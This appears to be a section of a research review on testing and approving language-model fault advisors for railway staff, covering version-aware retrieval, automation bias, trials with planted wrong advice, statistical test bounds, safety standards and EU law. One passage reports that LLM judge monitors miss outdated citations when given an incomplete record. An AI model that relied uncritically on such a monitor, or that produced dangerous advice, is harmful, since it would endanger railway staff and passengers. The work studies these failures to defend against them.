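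Version filters have produced the largest improvements. Huwiler and colleagues built a system that records which passages belong to which version and searches only the relevant ones. It answered all 20 version-specific questions correctly, while ordinary RAG answered 55% of them correctly. On the full set of 100 questions, accuracy rose from 58% to 90%.

The system was less accurate, at 60%, at finding changes that the release notes did not mention. It also helped a smaller language model less, raising overall accuracy only from 47% to 55%. The filter identifies the version in the question, but a driver reporting a fault is unlikely to name an issue of the Rule Book. A railway advisor should therefore use the date of the incident to choose the issue, and get the train class from the user or the train itself.

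Wang, Jin and colleagues filtered documents by version, place, date and the people they applied to before generating an answer. Their system scored 97.7 out of 100 on the 200 questions, compared with 88.1 for the Google service. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the filters, because the systems also used different models and searches. The researchers' company also sells the higher-scoring system. Strict filters could exclude a manual that is labelled with the wrong class. The company's system excludes a document only when its confidence in the label is high enough, and declines to answer if it cannot find enough evidence.

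Simply favouring recent documents helped less. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, it reduced the rate at which outdated text overturned correct answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The benefit was small when documents had no dates, and wrong dates could make outdated text more likely to overturn a correct answer.

Ahmed and colleagues gave two large models the same old guidance with a question date before or after it expired. With dates alone, the models rarely changed their answers correctly. If told when the guidance stopped applying, they did so in 47 to 50 of 50 cases. A passage from Issue 21 should therefore carry the words "applies until 5 June 2026" as well as its issue number.

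Requiring citations prevents only some errors. Wang, Jin and colleagues gave no marks to answers without a source. Two of the Google service's answers failed for this reason, but seven others were wrong even though they cited sources. Rossi and colleagues recommend always showing the sources so that operators can check the advice, but this helps only if operators have time to read them.

Another option is to have a second model check the answer before the user sees it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this on answers that cited internet standards that had been replaced. The judge models also received a record of which documents had replaced which. When the record was correct, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation, but a simple lookup in the record would have caught them too.

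When the researchers removed half of the replacements from the record, the judges still tended to rely on the record over the documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 affected errors from the documents alone, but only one when it also had the incomplete record. GPT-5.5 went from catching 23 to catching nine. When warned that the record was incomplete, both models again caught most of the errors that it had made them miss, but they also wrongly flagged more correct answers.

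A railway could avoid this by keeping the two checks separate. A program would look up each cited issue, and the judge would read the documents without seeing the program's result. For national modules, the program could use RSSB's public issue history as its record. The record is more likely to have gaps for local instructions and train operators' manuals, so the judge would be most useful there.

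General improvements also leave many faults unfixed. Kim and colleagues tried retrieving more passages, using a stronger model and having a model reorder the search results. Together, these changes fixed 43.1% of the faults evaluated, but only 10.2% in one of the five datasets.

None of these remedies would reliably prevent errors in which the advisor has the right rule but generates reasons not to follow it. To catch these errors, the railway could check each answer against its list of forbidden actions before showing it to the user. It would need to measure how many dangerous answers and how many correct ones the check blocked.

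## Do people act correctly on the advice?

When an AI advisor recommends the wrong procedure, a driver or signaller can still reject it. They can also reject a correct one or leave out a step. So a railway cannot infer from the advisor's accuracy how often its staff will handle faults correctly.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows that the advice is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice despite contrary information. For example, a signaller who has heard about a wagon on the line might still send a train past the red signal on the advisor's recommendation. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the AI did not prompt them. For example, a signaller might never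 ask the driver what is ahead because the advisor's answer left out that question.

Under-reliance is the opposite fault, rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

### A thousand faults

In an invented example, staff deal with 1,000 faults and the advisor is right about 950 of them. Staff follow 98% of the right advice and catch 40% of the wrong advice.

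| | Staff follow the advice | Staff reject the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (950) | 931 correct: appropriate reliance | 19 errors: under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong (50) | 30 errors: automation bias, if other evidence showed the advice was wrong | 20 correct: appropriate reliance |

Staff handle 951 of the 1,000 faults correctly. If the same staff would get 93% right without the advisor, the advisor reduces errors from 70 to 49. But 30 of those 49 errors come from following wrong advice. Staff working alone would probably have handled about 28 of those 30 faults correctly, provided the advisor's mistakes were no more common on difficult faults.

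The example assumes that rejecting correct advice always leads to an error, which is pessimistic because a signaller may reject one correct method and use another. If staff handled those 19 faults as accurately as they do without advice, they would get about 18 right and the total would rise to 969. The example also assumes that staff who catch wrong advice then find the right procedure, which is optimistic.

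The total can be written as a formula:

Share handled correctly = a × f + (1 − a) × c

Here a is the share of advice that is right, f the share of right advice that staff follow, and c the share of wrong advice that they catch. Because wrong advice is rare, c has little effect on the total. If staff caught none of it, they would still handle 931 faults correctly, one more than without the advisor. But if they followed only 95% of the right advice, the total would fall to about 922, below the 930 they handle correctly without it. A railway that looked only at the total could conclude that staff should stop questioning the advisor. It therefore needs to report the errors caused by following wrong advice separately, since one of them could cause a collision, while most of the errors the advisor prevented might have caused only delays.

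The 40% catch rate is close to the one measured in an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants rejected about 39% of its wrong advice, but also about 28% of its right advice. They got the right answer in 64% of trials, when following every recommendation would have given them 75%. Adding explanations and other detail changed how often they followed the advice, but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong.

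### Drivers and signallers in simulators

Nobody seems to have published a test in which drivers or signallers received wrong advice from a language model. The railway evidence comes mainly from systems that drive trains or set routes automatically. It is relevant because those systems also change people's workload and attention.

*ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch simulation for Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership. The simulation involved seven drivers, 13 traffic controllers (the Dutch equivalent of signallers) and six network controllers, who replan services across a wider area. Each team worked through two disrupted timetables with ordinary trains, then repeated both with trains that accelerated and braked automatically while the driver supervised.

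When trains ran late, automation raised the traffic controllers' average workload from 2.8 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale, and the network controllers' from 2.2 to 3.3. In the other scenario, which included a points failure, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant. Drivers' workload stayed about the same.

The increase in workload is more convincing because staff had already faced the same scenarios that morning and said this made them easier the second time. The researchers attribute the increase to a mismatch between the system and Dutch working practices. Traffic controllers normally deal with a delay locally, but the automated trains followed the planned times, so network controllers had to change the plan. Other simulator studies found that automation reduced signallers' workload, so the Dutch result is probably specific to this design. An AI advisor could cause similar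 extra work if it gave the signaller someone else's task.

Trust in automation fell during the day from 3.5 to 3.2 out of five, possibly in part because technical problems sometimes interrupted the sessions. The interruptions also led the team to abandon its plan to measure performance from the system's logs, and the simulator could not reproduce an accident or emergency, so the study provides no evidence about whether staff took the right action. *Impact of automation*, by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, is a better model for a trial. The researchers compared three levels of automatic route setting in normal and disrupted running, and measured signallers' performance and activity as well as their workload.

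Taking over from failed automation is difficult because drivers who supervise a train instead of driving it become less vigilant and slower to react, according to Dressler and colleagues' review of earlier research. Automation may reduce everyday errors but increase the risk of rare, serious ones when a person suddenly has to act after long inactivity. They cite a 2019 derailment on the Bucharest metro, which they link to software limitations and a driver who trusted the automation too much and did not intervene adequately.

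A driver with an AI advisor is still driving, so boredom should be less of a problem. But a driver who has left the diagnosis to the advisor may not know which checks matter if the connection drops halfway through. Schackmann, Dreßler and colleagues (2026), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Train Operation*, studied takeover requests that direct a remote operator's attention. An advisor could similarly keep an on-screen list of completed steps and current readings that remains available after a failure.

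Drivers may welcome such a tool. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, interviewed eight people from the British industry, who were cautious about automation but positive about technology that assists drivers. Their attitudes do not predict how well they would spot a mistake. More usefully, the study found that drivers differed widely in how much control they ceded to signallers. If a signaller accepts wrong advice, the driver receives it as an ordinary instruction, and only some drivers may question it. At Bletchley, three signalling staff checked an impossible route without noticing the problem, so a second person is not a reliable safeguard either.

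### Professionals who received wrong advice

The best experiments with language models come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment with deliberate errors in the advice. The 44 physicians, recruited in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically.

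Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. The researchers gave half of the physicians unaltered recommendations and gave the other half a set with errors inserted into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The advice contained errors in only half of the second group's cases, so if those cases account for the whole drop, scores on them fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably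 larger.

ChatGPT-4o's age matters little here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and measured how physicians responded. A more serious limitation is that no group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that made this comparison. Wrong AI recommendations reduced their accuracy significantly below its unaided level.

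Railway advisors that use RAG show their sources, which should help staff catch mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a RAG system for skin diseases. Each of the 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw the system's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether the passages supported that answer, and could change their own. The system made its errors itself; the researchers did not plant them.

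Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the system's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. According to the published counts, the system was right in 644 of the 736 decisions. The physicians' final answers were right in 577 of those 644 (90%) and in 31 of the 92 where the system was wrong (34%). If the railway example used that 90% rate instead of the invented 98%, staff would do worse with the advisor than alone.

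Citations helped physicians when the advice was right but misled them when it was wrong. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the system disagreed. Physicians who thought no citation supported the system kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, but those who thought a citation did support it kept theirs in only eight of 23. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so the study does not prove that the citations caused them to change their answers. Train drivers could still be misled in a similar way. A passage about the right fault on the wrong class of train looks relevant, and a driver who opens it may become more confident in the wrong procedure.

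Professionals can also make too little use of good advice. In the randomised part of *First, do NOHARM*, 101 American physicians wrote treatment plans with conventional resources only, with GPT-5.4, or with any tool they chose. AI assistance improved their plans, but they often left out appropriate recommendations the model had given them. If they had included all its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they actually wrote and the model's.

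The direction of these effects probably carries over to railways, but their size may not. The physicians had several minutes for each written case, and no patient was at risk. A signaller has less time but can often settle the question by looking up one binding rule, and a driver repeats safety messages back. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised studies of such tools have used fixed texts or structured tasks instead of a situation that develops during the test.

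*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of earlier experiments, found that much of the evidence for automation bias came from paid online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own jobs, and four such studies found no automation bias. However, the results from Pakistan show that expertise and training do not remove the problem.

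The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. A driver who has to leave the advisor, open another app and search a long module will probably check the advice less often than one who can tap the citation and see the clause.

### A trial with planted errors

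A railway could measure these effects by giving staff the same fault scenarios in a simulator with and without the advisor, and making the advice deliberately wrong in some scenarios. Without the advisor, staff should have everything they normally use, including the Rule Book app and the telephone. Otherwise the trial would compare the advisor with less help than staff really have.

No participant should see the same scenario twice, because they would remember the answer, as the Dutch staff did. One signaller could handle scenario 1 with the advisor and scenario 2 without it, while another does the reverse. Testers should also vary which condition comes first, so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally.

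Suppose 48 signallers each handle 20 scenarios, ten of them with an advisor that is right eight times and wrong twice. This gives 480 results without the advisor, 384 with right advice and 96 with wrong advice. If signallers caught 40% of the wrong advice, the margin of error on that figure would be about ten percentage points. It would be somewhat wider in practice, because results from the same person tend to be alike.

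A trial of this size could show that staff miss a lot of wrong advice, but it could not confirm the example's improvement from 93.0% to 95.1%, because the margin of error on that difference would be nearly three points.

The advice in this trial is wrong 20% of the time, compared with 5% in the example, so testers should measure f and c separately and put them into the formula with the advisor's real accuracy. Averaging the results would make the advisor look much worse than it is. Frequent errors may also make participants suspicious, so the measured catch rate could be too high. Testers can reduce this suspicion by starting the trial with several right answers, and can check for it by giving some participants only one wrong answer in ten.

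The planted errors should come from the advisor's own failures in earlier tests and include missing steps as well as wrong actions. Each error needs some evidence that would let a careful person notice it. In the red-signal scenario, for instance, the advisor could recommend asking the technician to override the track circuit and cite the module that forbids this. A signaller who opened the right section could catch the error.

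Chanda and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the advice and the quality of its citations independently. Both right and wrong answers would come with a passage that was only on the same topic, a passage that contradicted the advice, or no passage. Right answers could also come with a passage that supported them. Comparing these groups would show whether staff were more likely to follow wrong advice when its citation only looked relevant.

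| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Correct action | Apply the safety gate to what staff did in the simulator, whatever the advisor recommended |
| Reliance | Count how much right advice staff followed and how much wrong advice they rejected |
| Time | Time each run from the first sign of the fault to the correct action |
| Communication errors | Count wrong signal numbers, missing repeat-backs and instructions to the wrong person |
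| Source checking | Log whether staff opened the cited clause before acting, then ask them what it required |
| Workload | Ask for a rating after each scenario |

Logging whether staff opened a source is not enough, because the physicians who accepted wrong answers had the cited text in front of them. Time should be measured separately because better decisions can be slower. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient care but took longer.

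Testers could ask a separate group to state what they would do before seeing the advice. This would show who changed a right decision to a wrong one. But it takes time, and committing to an answer may make people more critical of the advisor, so the results would not represent ordinary use unless the railway required staff to do the same.

The advisor should also stop working partway through a few scenarios, to test whether staff can continue without it. Afterwards, testers must show participants every planted error and the correct procedure.

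### Inexperienced staff and loss of skill

Supporters often argue that AI advisors help inexperienced staff most, which is what JR East expects. Critics argue that staff who rely on an advisor will lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes. They could both be right, because the benefit comes from correct advice and the lost skill matters when the advice is wrong.

A study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a pattern that fits both. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

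| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists did almost as well as very experienced ones when the suggestions were right, but when the suggestions were wrong, they were correct less than half as often as the very experienced ones. The figures include no results without suggestions, so they do not show how much the suggestions helped. If railway staff caught wrong advice at these rates, inexperienced staff would follow 40 of the 50 wrong answers in the thousand-fault example, and very experienced staff would follow 27.

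Inexperienced staff could still gain more overall. If they handled only 80% of faults correctly alone, an advisor that raised this to 94% would prevent many errors, even though they followed most of its wrong advice. A railway might reasonably let them use the advisor for diagnosis but require an experienced colleague to confirm any advice about moving a train.

The study does not show that using AI erodes skill, because it compared people with different amounts of experience at one point in time. The railway evidence is also indirect. Dressler and colleagues identify loss of skill as a risk from their literature review, and drivers in the Dutch simulation named it as a concern, but the simulation did not measure it. Loss of skill is plausible in fault handling because serious faults are rare, and if the advisor does the reasoning each time, staff lose some of their few chances to practise.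 But an advisor that shows the relevant clause and explains why it applies might teach staff rules they would otherwise seldom read.

A loss of skill could go unnoticed in ordinary performance figures for years. If the catch rate in the example fell from 40% to 20%, staff would still handle 941 faults correctly, down from 951. The loss would become obvious only when the advisor was unavailable or made a dangerous mistake.

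A railway can check for loss of skill earlier by testing staff without the advisor before it is introduced and again after six and twelve months, using new scenarios of similar difficulty. Each round should also include some wrong advice, and a group that has not used the advisor should take the same tests. If only the advisor's users get worse, the railway could schedule regular simulator sessions without it.

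## How much testing is enough before use in service?

Testing can put an upper limit on how often an AI advisor might give dangerous advice, but it cannot prove that the advisor never will. After 300 scenarios without a dangerous answer, the true rate could still be about 1%. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such scenarios, probably more than any railway could write and check. Testing alone may justify using an advisor to diagnose faults on a stationary train, but advice on moving trains needs other safeguards as well.

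### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the advisor answers a scenario dangerously. If the scenarios are independent, the chance of no dangerous answer in n of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would produce a clean result only one time in 20:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The multiplier rises if the test finds any dangerous answers:

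| Dangerous answers found | 95% upper bound | Scenarios needed to show at most 1% | Scenarios needed to show at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 63,000 |

Testers have to choose the number of scenarios, n, before they start. If they add scenarios after each dangerous answer and stop when the bound looks acceptable, their real confidence is below 95%.

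For very small tests, the exact formula gives a slightly lower figure than 3/n. Luo and colleagues published about nine answers on simulated train faults. Even if all nine had been correct, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers would have been 28%.

The rule also assumes that the scenarios are independent, which is rarely true. A tester can turn 30 faults into 300 scenarios by changing the station, the time and the train number. If an advisor always handles the ten versions of a fault the same way, the test gives only 30 independent results, and the bound is about 10% instead of 1%.

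Most sets of near-duplicates fall somewhere in between. With m versions of each fault and a correlation r between their results, the effective number of scenarios is:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

For 300 scenarios in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, this gives an effective sample size of 300/5.5, or about 55, and a bound of about 5.5%. Strong correlations are plausible, because GPT-5.6-sol's success in the aircraft test depended heavily on the type of emergency. Running the same 100 scenarios 300 times each produces 30,000 answers and a good measure of consistency, but no evidence about scenarios outside that set.

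The bound also applies only to the mix of faults in the test. Suppose an advisor never gives dangerous advice on traction faults but does so in 5% of signal failures. A test with 270 traction faults and 30 signal failures has a 21% chance of finding no dangerous advice (0.95^30), and the railway would then quote a bound of 1%. If half the faults in service were signal failures, the true rate of dangerous advice would be 2.5%. Testers should therefore calculate a separate bound for each type of fault. With no dangerous advice in 30 signal failures, the bound for that type would be only about 10%.

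Past faults will not provide enough rare cases for testing. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (Bouketta, Niar and Ouarnoughi, 2026), a survey of 68 studies, identifies the scarcity of safety-critical faults as a recurring problem. It also reports that many systems did well in controlled experiments but not with real railway data. The surveyed systems detect faults from sensor data, but an advisor tested on tidy written scenarios could likewise do well in tests and poorly in service.

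### What railway safety standards ask for

Railways normally approve safety equipment by assessing hazards rather than by counting failure-free tests. Under the European standard EN 50126, they first list the hazards, estimate how often each could occur and what it could lead to, and set a tolerable hazard rate. EN 50129 covers the safety case, which is the documented argument that electronic signalling equipment meets its targets.

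Engineers then assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL). At SIL 1, the tolerable rate is between one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and one in a million. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so at SIL 4 the rate is between one in 100 million hours and one in a billion.

An invented example shows how far a test set is from these figures. Staff in one region ask an advisor 2,000 questions a year about moving trains past failed equipment. If 1% of the answers were dangerous, staff would receive 20 dangerous answers a year. If they caught 40% of these, they would act on the other 12. And if one unchecked section in 500 contained an obstruction, they would send a train towards an obstruction about once every 42 years.

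At a rate of one in 10,000, staff would act on a dangerous answer about once in eight years, or 1.4 times per 100,000 hours. Even 30,000 scenarios without a failure would therefore fall just short of showing that this function meets SIL 1. The comparison is rough because SILs apply to technical functions, not to the people who use them.

The numbers are also only part of a SIL. Hardware wears out at a rate that engineers can estimate, but software fails in the same way whenever the same conditions recur. The standards therefore rely mainly on disciplined methods for specifying, designing and checking software, which become more demanding at higher levels. A language model is hard to fit into this approach because nobody wrote a specification that its answers can be traced to.

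Lecomte and Germain (2026), in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, describe one way to avoid the problem. They work for CLEARSY, a French railway safety company, and use a language model to help write rules and scenarios for checking trackside data. A solver or simulator then tests the model's output, and a person reviews it. This process has caught a generated scenario that was correctly formatted but broke the signalling rules. They also report that EN 50716, the current software standard, highly recommends formal methods (mathematical checks of this kind) at every SIL.

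Fault advice is harder to check than trackside data, and even for that data, Lecomte and Germain could check only 43 of 147 catalogued rules using the track model, and had formalised 22 of them. A program could check an advisor's signal numbers, cited clauses and forbidden actions, but not whether "have a look first" is a sufficient instruction to examine the line.

A separate check on the advisor's answers can still reduce the amount of testing. If the advisor gives no dangerous answers in 300 scenarios, the upper bound on its rate of dangerous answers is 1%. If the check blocks all of 30 planted dangerous answers, it misses at most about 10% of them in general. Together, these results support a rate of 0.1% for dangerous answers that get past the check, with at least 90% confidence, after 330 tests instead of 3,000. But the 10% figure means little unless the planted answers resemble the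 advisor's real mistakes.

The EU's common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment covers decisions to introduce changes, including operational and organisational ones. Britain has kept its own version since leaving the EU. The railway first decides whether a change is significant, considering its novelty, complexity, the consequences of failure and how easily staff could monitor or reverse it. If the change is significant, the railway must identify the hazards and show that it has controlled each one, and an independent body assesses the work.

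The railway can show this by following an established code of practice, comparing the advisor with a similar system already accepted as safe, or estimating the risk explicitly. No established code seems to exist for language-model advice. The obvious comparison is with staff who use the Rule Book and telephone a controller, and a simulator trial with and without the advisor could provide the evidence.

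Hunter and colleagues interviewed people about opening new lines. The interviewees said they followed guidelines from earlier routes, which the industry updates after incidents. An AI advisor has no such history, so a railway that waited for incidents to reveal the advisor's faults would be putting its passengers at risk.

### Is an advisor safety-related if a person decides?

Opponents of strict classification argue that the advisor doesn't control anything. The signaller remains responsible, knows the rules and can reject its advice, just as they can a colleague's. Strict classification could also keep a useful tool out of service and leave staff to make the mistakes they make now. Caution can also increase risk. A union safety official told Hunter and colleagues that closing a railway pushes people into cars, which raises the overall risk that day.

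Those who say yes argue that the person is a weak safeguard when the advice matters. During degraded working, the interlocking may not stop a wrong movement, and people can miss the mistake too, as the signalling staff did at Bletchley and many physicians did in the experiments with wrong AI advice.

The dispute also affects who takes the blame. Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that accountability for new risks should rest with those who design, make and deploy the technology. They are writing about machinery, but a signaller with 30 seconds to judge a fluent answer is in a similar position to the forklift driver in their example, whose automatic brake fails without explanation.

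The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples from other sectors that support each side. A system that warns electricity controllers of a possible outage is not high-risk, because it adds to their options and a false warning does not itself cause an outage. A system that supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdown procedures is high-risk. So is a tool that translates between a control centre and public transport drivers, even though it makes no recommendations.

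Advice needs stricter testing if a wrong answer could create a new danger. Wrong advice about movements can, so railways should treat movement advice as safety-related, along with any instruction to isolate brakes or protection equipment. They could treat a ranked list of likely causes less strictly, provided technicians test the equipment before trains rely on it. The common safety method similarly reserves its strictest target, one failure in a billion operating hours, for technical functions whose failure could by itself cause an accident with multiple fatalities. If a railway argues that this target does not apply because staff would catch wrong advice, it should first have measured how often they do.

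### What the law says in December 2026

The EU's AI Act does not yet impose detailed requirements on railway fault advisors. Its high-risk rules start to apply to AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), which amended the act from 27 July 2026.

Even then, most of them will not apply directly to railways. The act places rail interoperability law in Section B of its Annex I. For high-risk systems in that group, only the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and the closing articles apply directly. Other requirements, such as those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, have to come through railway legislation. *Article 106* requires the European Commission to take them into account when it adopts later rail acts on AI safety components.

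An advisor would count as high-risk only if it were a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product required a third-party conformity assessment. The amended act defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. It excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

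The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count incorrect outputs and late responses as failures, and can also cover add-ons and remote services. This suggests that a supplier could not avoid the high-risk category just by calling its product an assistant. The draft dates from May 2026, before the amendments, and its only railway example is an on-board system that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions. It is unclear whether an advisor on a signaller's separate tablet would be part of a regulated product.

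The act's other route to high-risk status, for safety components in critical infrastructure, probably does not cover railways. The Austrian regulator RTR lists the sectors as digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity.

A supplier that wanted to follow the high-risk requirements voluntarily would have few standards to work from. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared.

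Railway authorities and operators have published even less about AI fault advice. In the group policy it adopted in April, JR East (2026) promised human-in-the-loop mechanisms and safeguards against unexpected behaviour, but set no error rate, sample size or stopping rule. Japan's transport ministry gave the company's older signal-fault advisor an award, which is not a safety approval. In Britain, neither RSSB nor the rail regulator appears to have published criteria for AI advice during a fault, so a railway there would have to rely on its general safety duties and the common safety method.

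### Approval in five stages

A railway can limit the harm from an undiscovered weakness by introducing the advisor in stages. The thresholds below are suggestions, and each railway should set its own, based on its hazard analysis, before testing begins.

| Stage | Evidence needed to continue | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past faults | No dangerous answer in 300 independent cases for each type of advice, with every case new to the developers | Any dangerous answer, until the developers have fixed the cause and the advisor passes a new set |
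| Simulator | Success in every repeated run of the critical scenarios, and fewer dangerous actions by staff with the advisor than without it | Staff follow wrong advice more often than the hazard analysis assumed |
| Silent running beside staff | Complete inputs, prompt answers and no dangerous answer in several hundred live faults | The advisor uses the wrong train class or rule issue, or answers too late to help |
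| Limited use | Better fault handling than at similar sites without the advisor, and no dangerous action caused by its advice | Staff act on dangerous advice, or cannot manage when the advisor is off |
| Wider use with monitoring | Regular expert review of answers, with error rates inside the approved limits | An unexplained rise in errors, or any change that the railway has not tested |

Replaying past faults comes first because it is cheap and puts nobody at risk. The test is fair only if testers keep those faults out of the advisor's database.

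In silent running, the advisor receives live information but staff do not see its answers. This tests it under conditions that written scenarios leave out, such as noisy radio calls, missing readings and three faults at once. In the invented region with 2,000 movement questions a year, it would take about eight weeks to collect 300 questions and 15 years to collect 30,000.

Silent running tests only part of an advisor's behaviour, because nobody acts on the advice. If the advisor recommends asking the driver what is ahead and the signaller does not ask, the advisor never receives the reply. Experts can therefore judge its first answer but often not the rest of the procedure, so the simulator stage has to come first. Reviewers also need to agree in advance what to do if they see staff making a dangerous mistake that the hidden advisor has flagged.

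Limited use should start where a mistake is easiest to correct, such as diagnosing faults on one class of train at one depot. Movement advice should come later, and an experienced colleague should confirm it. In the EU, testing a high-risk railway system in real conditions before approval would require a national framework and a plan agreed with the responsible authority. The amended act allows member states to create these frameworks but does not require it.

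Monitoring in service cannot make up for weak testing. If experts review 300 randomly chosen answers each quarter and 1% of all answers are dangerous, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous answer. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance falls to 26%. Reviewers should therefore also look at every answer about train movements and every case in which staff rejected the advice. For each one, the railway needs to log the question, the retrieved passages, the answer, the versions in use and what staff did.

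### What a change does to the evidence

Test results apply only to the combination of model, prompt, document store and rule book that was tested. Changing any of these can alter answers that seem unrelated to the change.

A newer model can be worse at some tasks, as GLM-5.2 was on one kind of engine failure in the aircraft test. Adding one instruction to a prompt can matter just as much, as Ahmed and colleagues found in tests with outdated documents. A new document can push the right passage out of the search results for an old question. A new issue of the rule book can make a previously correct answer wrong.

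The railway therefore needs a contract that prevents the supplier from changing the model without notice. It also needs a regression set, a fixed collection of scenarios with known right answers that testers run before and after every change. The set should cover every forbidden action, every type of fault and every mistake the advisor has made before.

Testers should compare the old and new versions of an advisor scenario by scenario. If the old version passes 190 of 200 scenarios and the new one passes 192, the new version may have fixed eight scenarios and broken six. If it now advises sending a train past a red signal without a check of the line in one of those six, that failure alone should block the release.

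Testers also need to repeat each scenario, because a language model's answers vary. If a change lowers the success rate on one scenario from 100% to 70%, a single run has only a 30% chance of revealing it, while ten runs have a 97% chance of including at least one failure.

When a rule changes, its owner should confirm the new correct answer for every affected scenario, and testers should keep the old answer with its expiry date. They can then check that the advisor changes its answer on the right day. Its answers to all other scenarios should stay the same.

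Passing a regression set does not re-establish the rule-of-three bound on the failure rate, because developers see the failures and adjust the advisor until it passes. The scenarios are then no longer a fresh sample. After a small correction to one document, the regression set and some new scenarios on the changed clause may be enough. A new model needs a full set of unseen cases, another simulator trial and a period of silent running.

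Twelve small monthly prompt adjustments could also add up to a very different advisor from the one the railway approved. When a railway decides whether a change is significant, the common safety method requires it to consider recent changes that it earlier judged too minor to assess.

If an update fails, the railway can normally go back to the previous version. After a rule change, however, the previous version may give outdated advice. The railway then has to switch the advisor off for the affected procedures, and staff work from the Rule Book until a new version passes.
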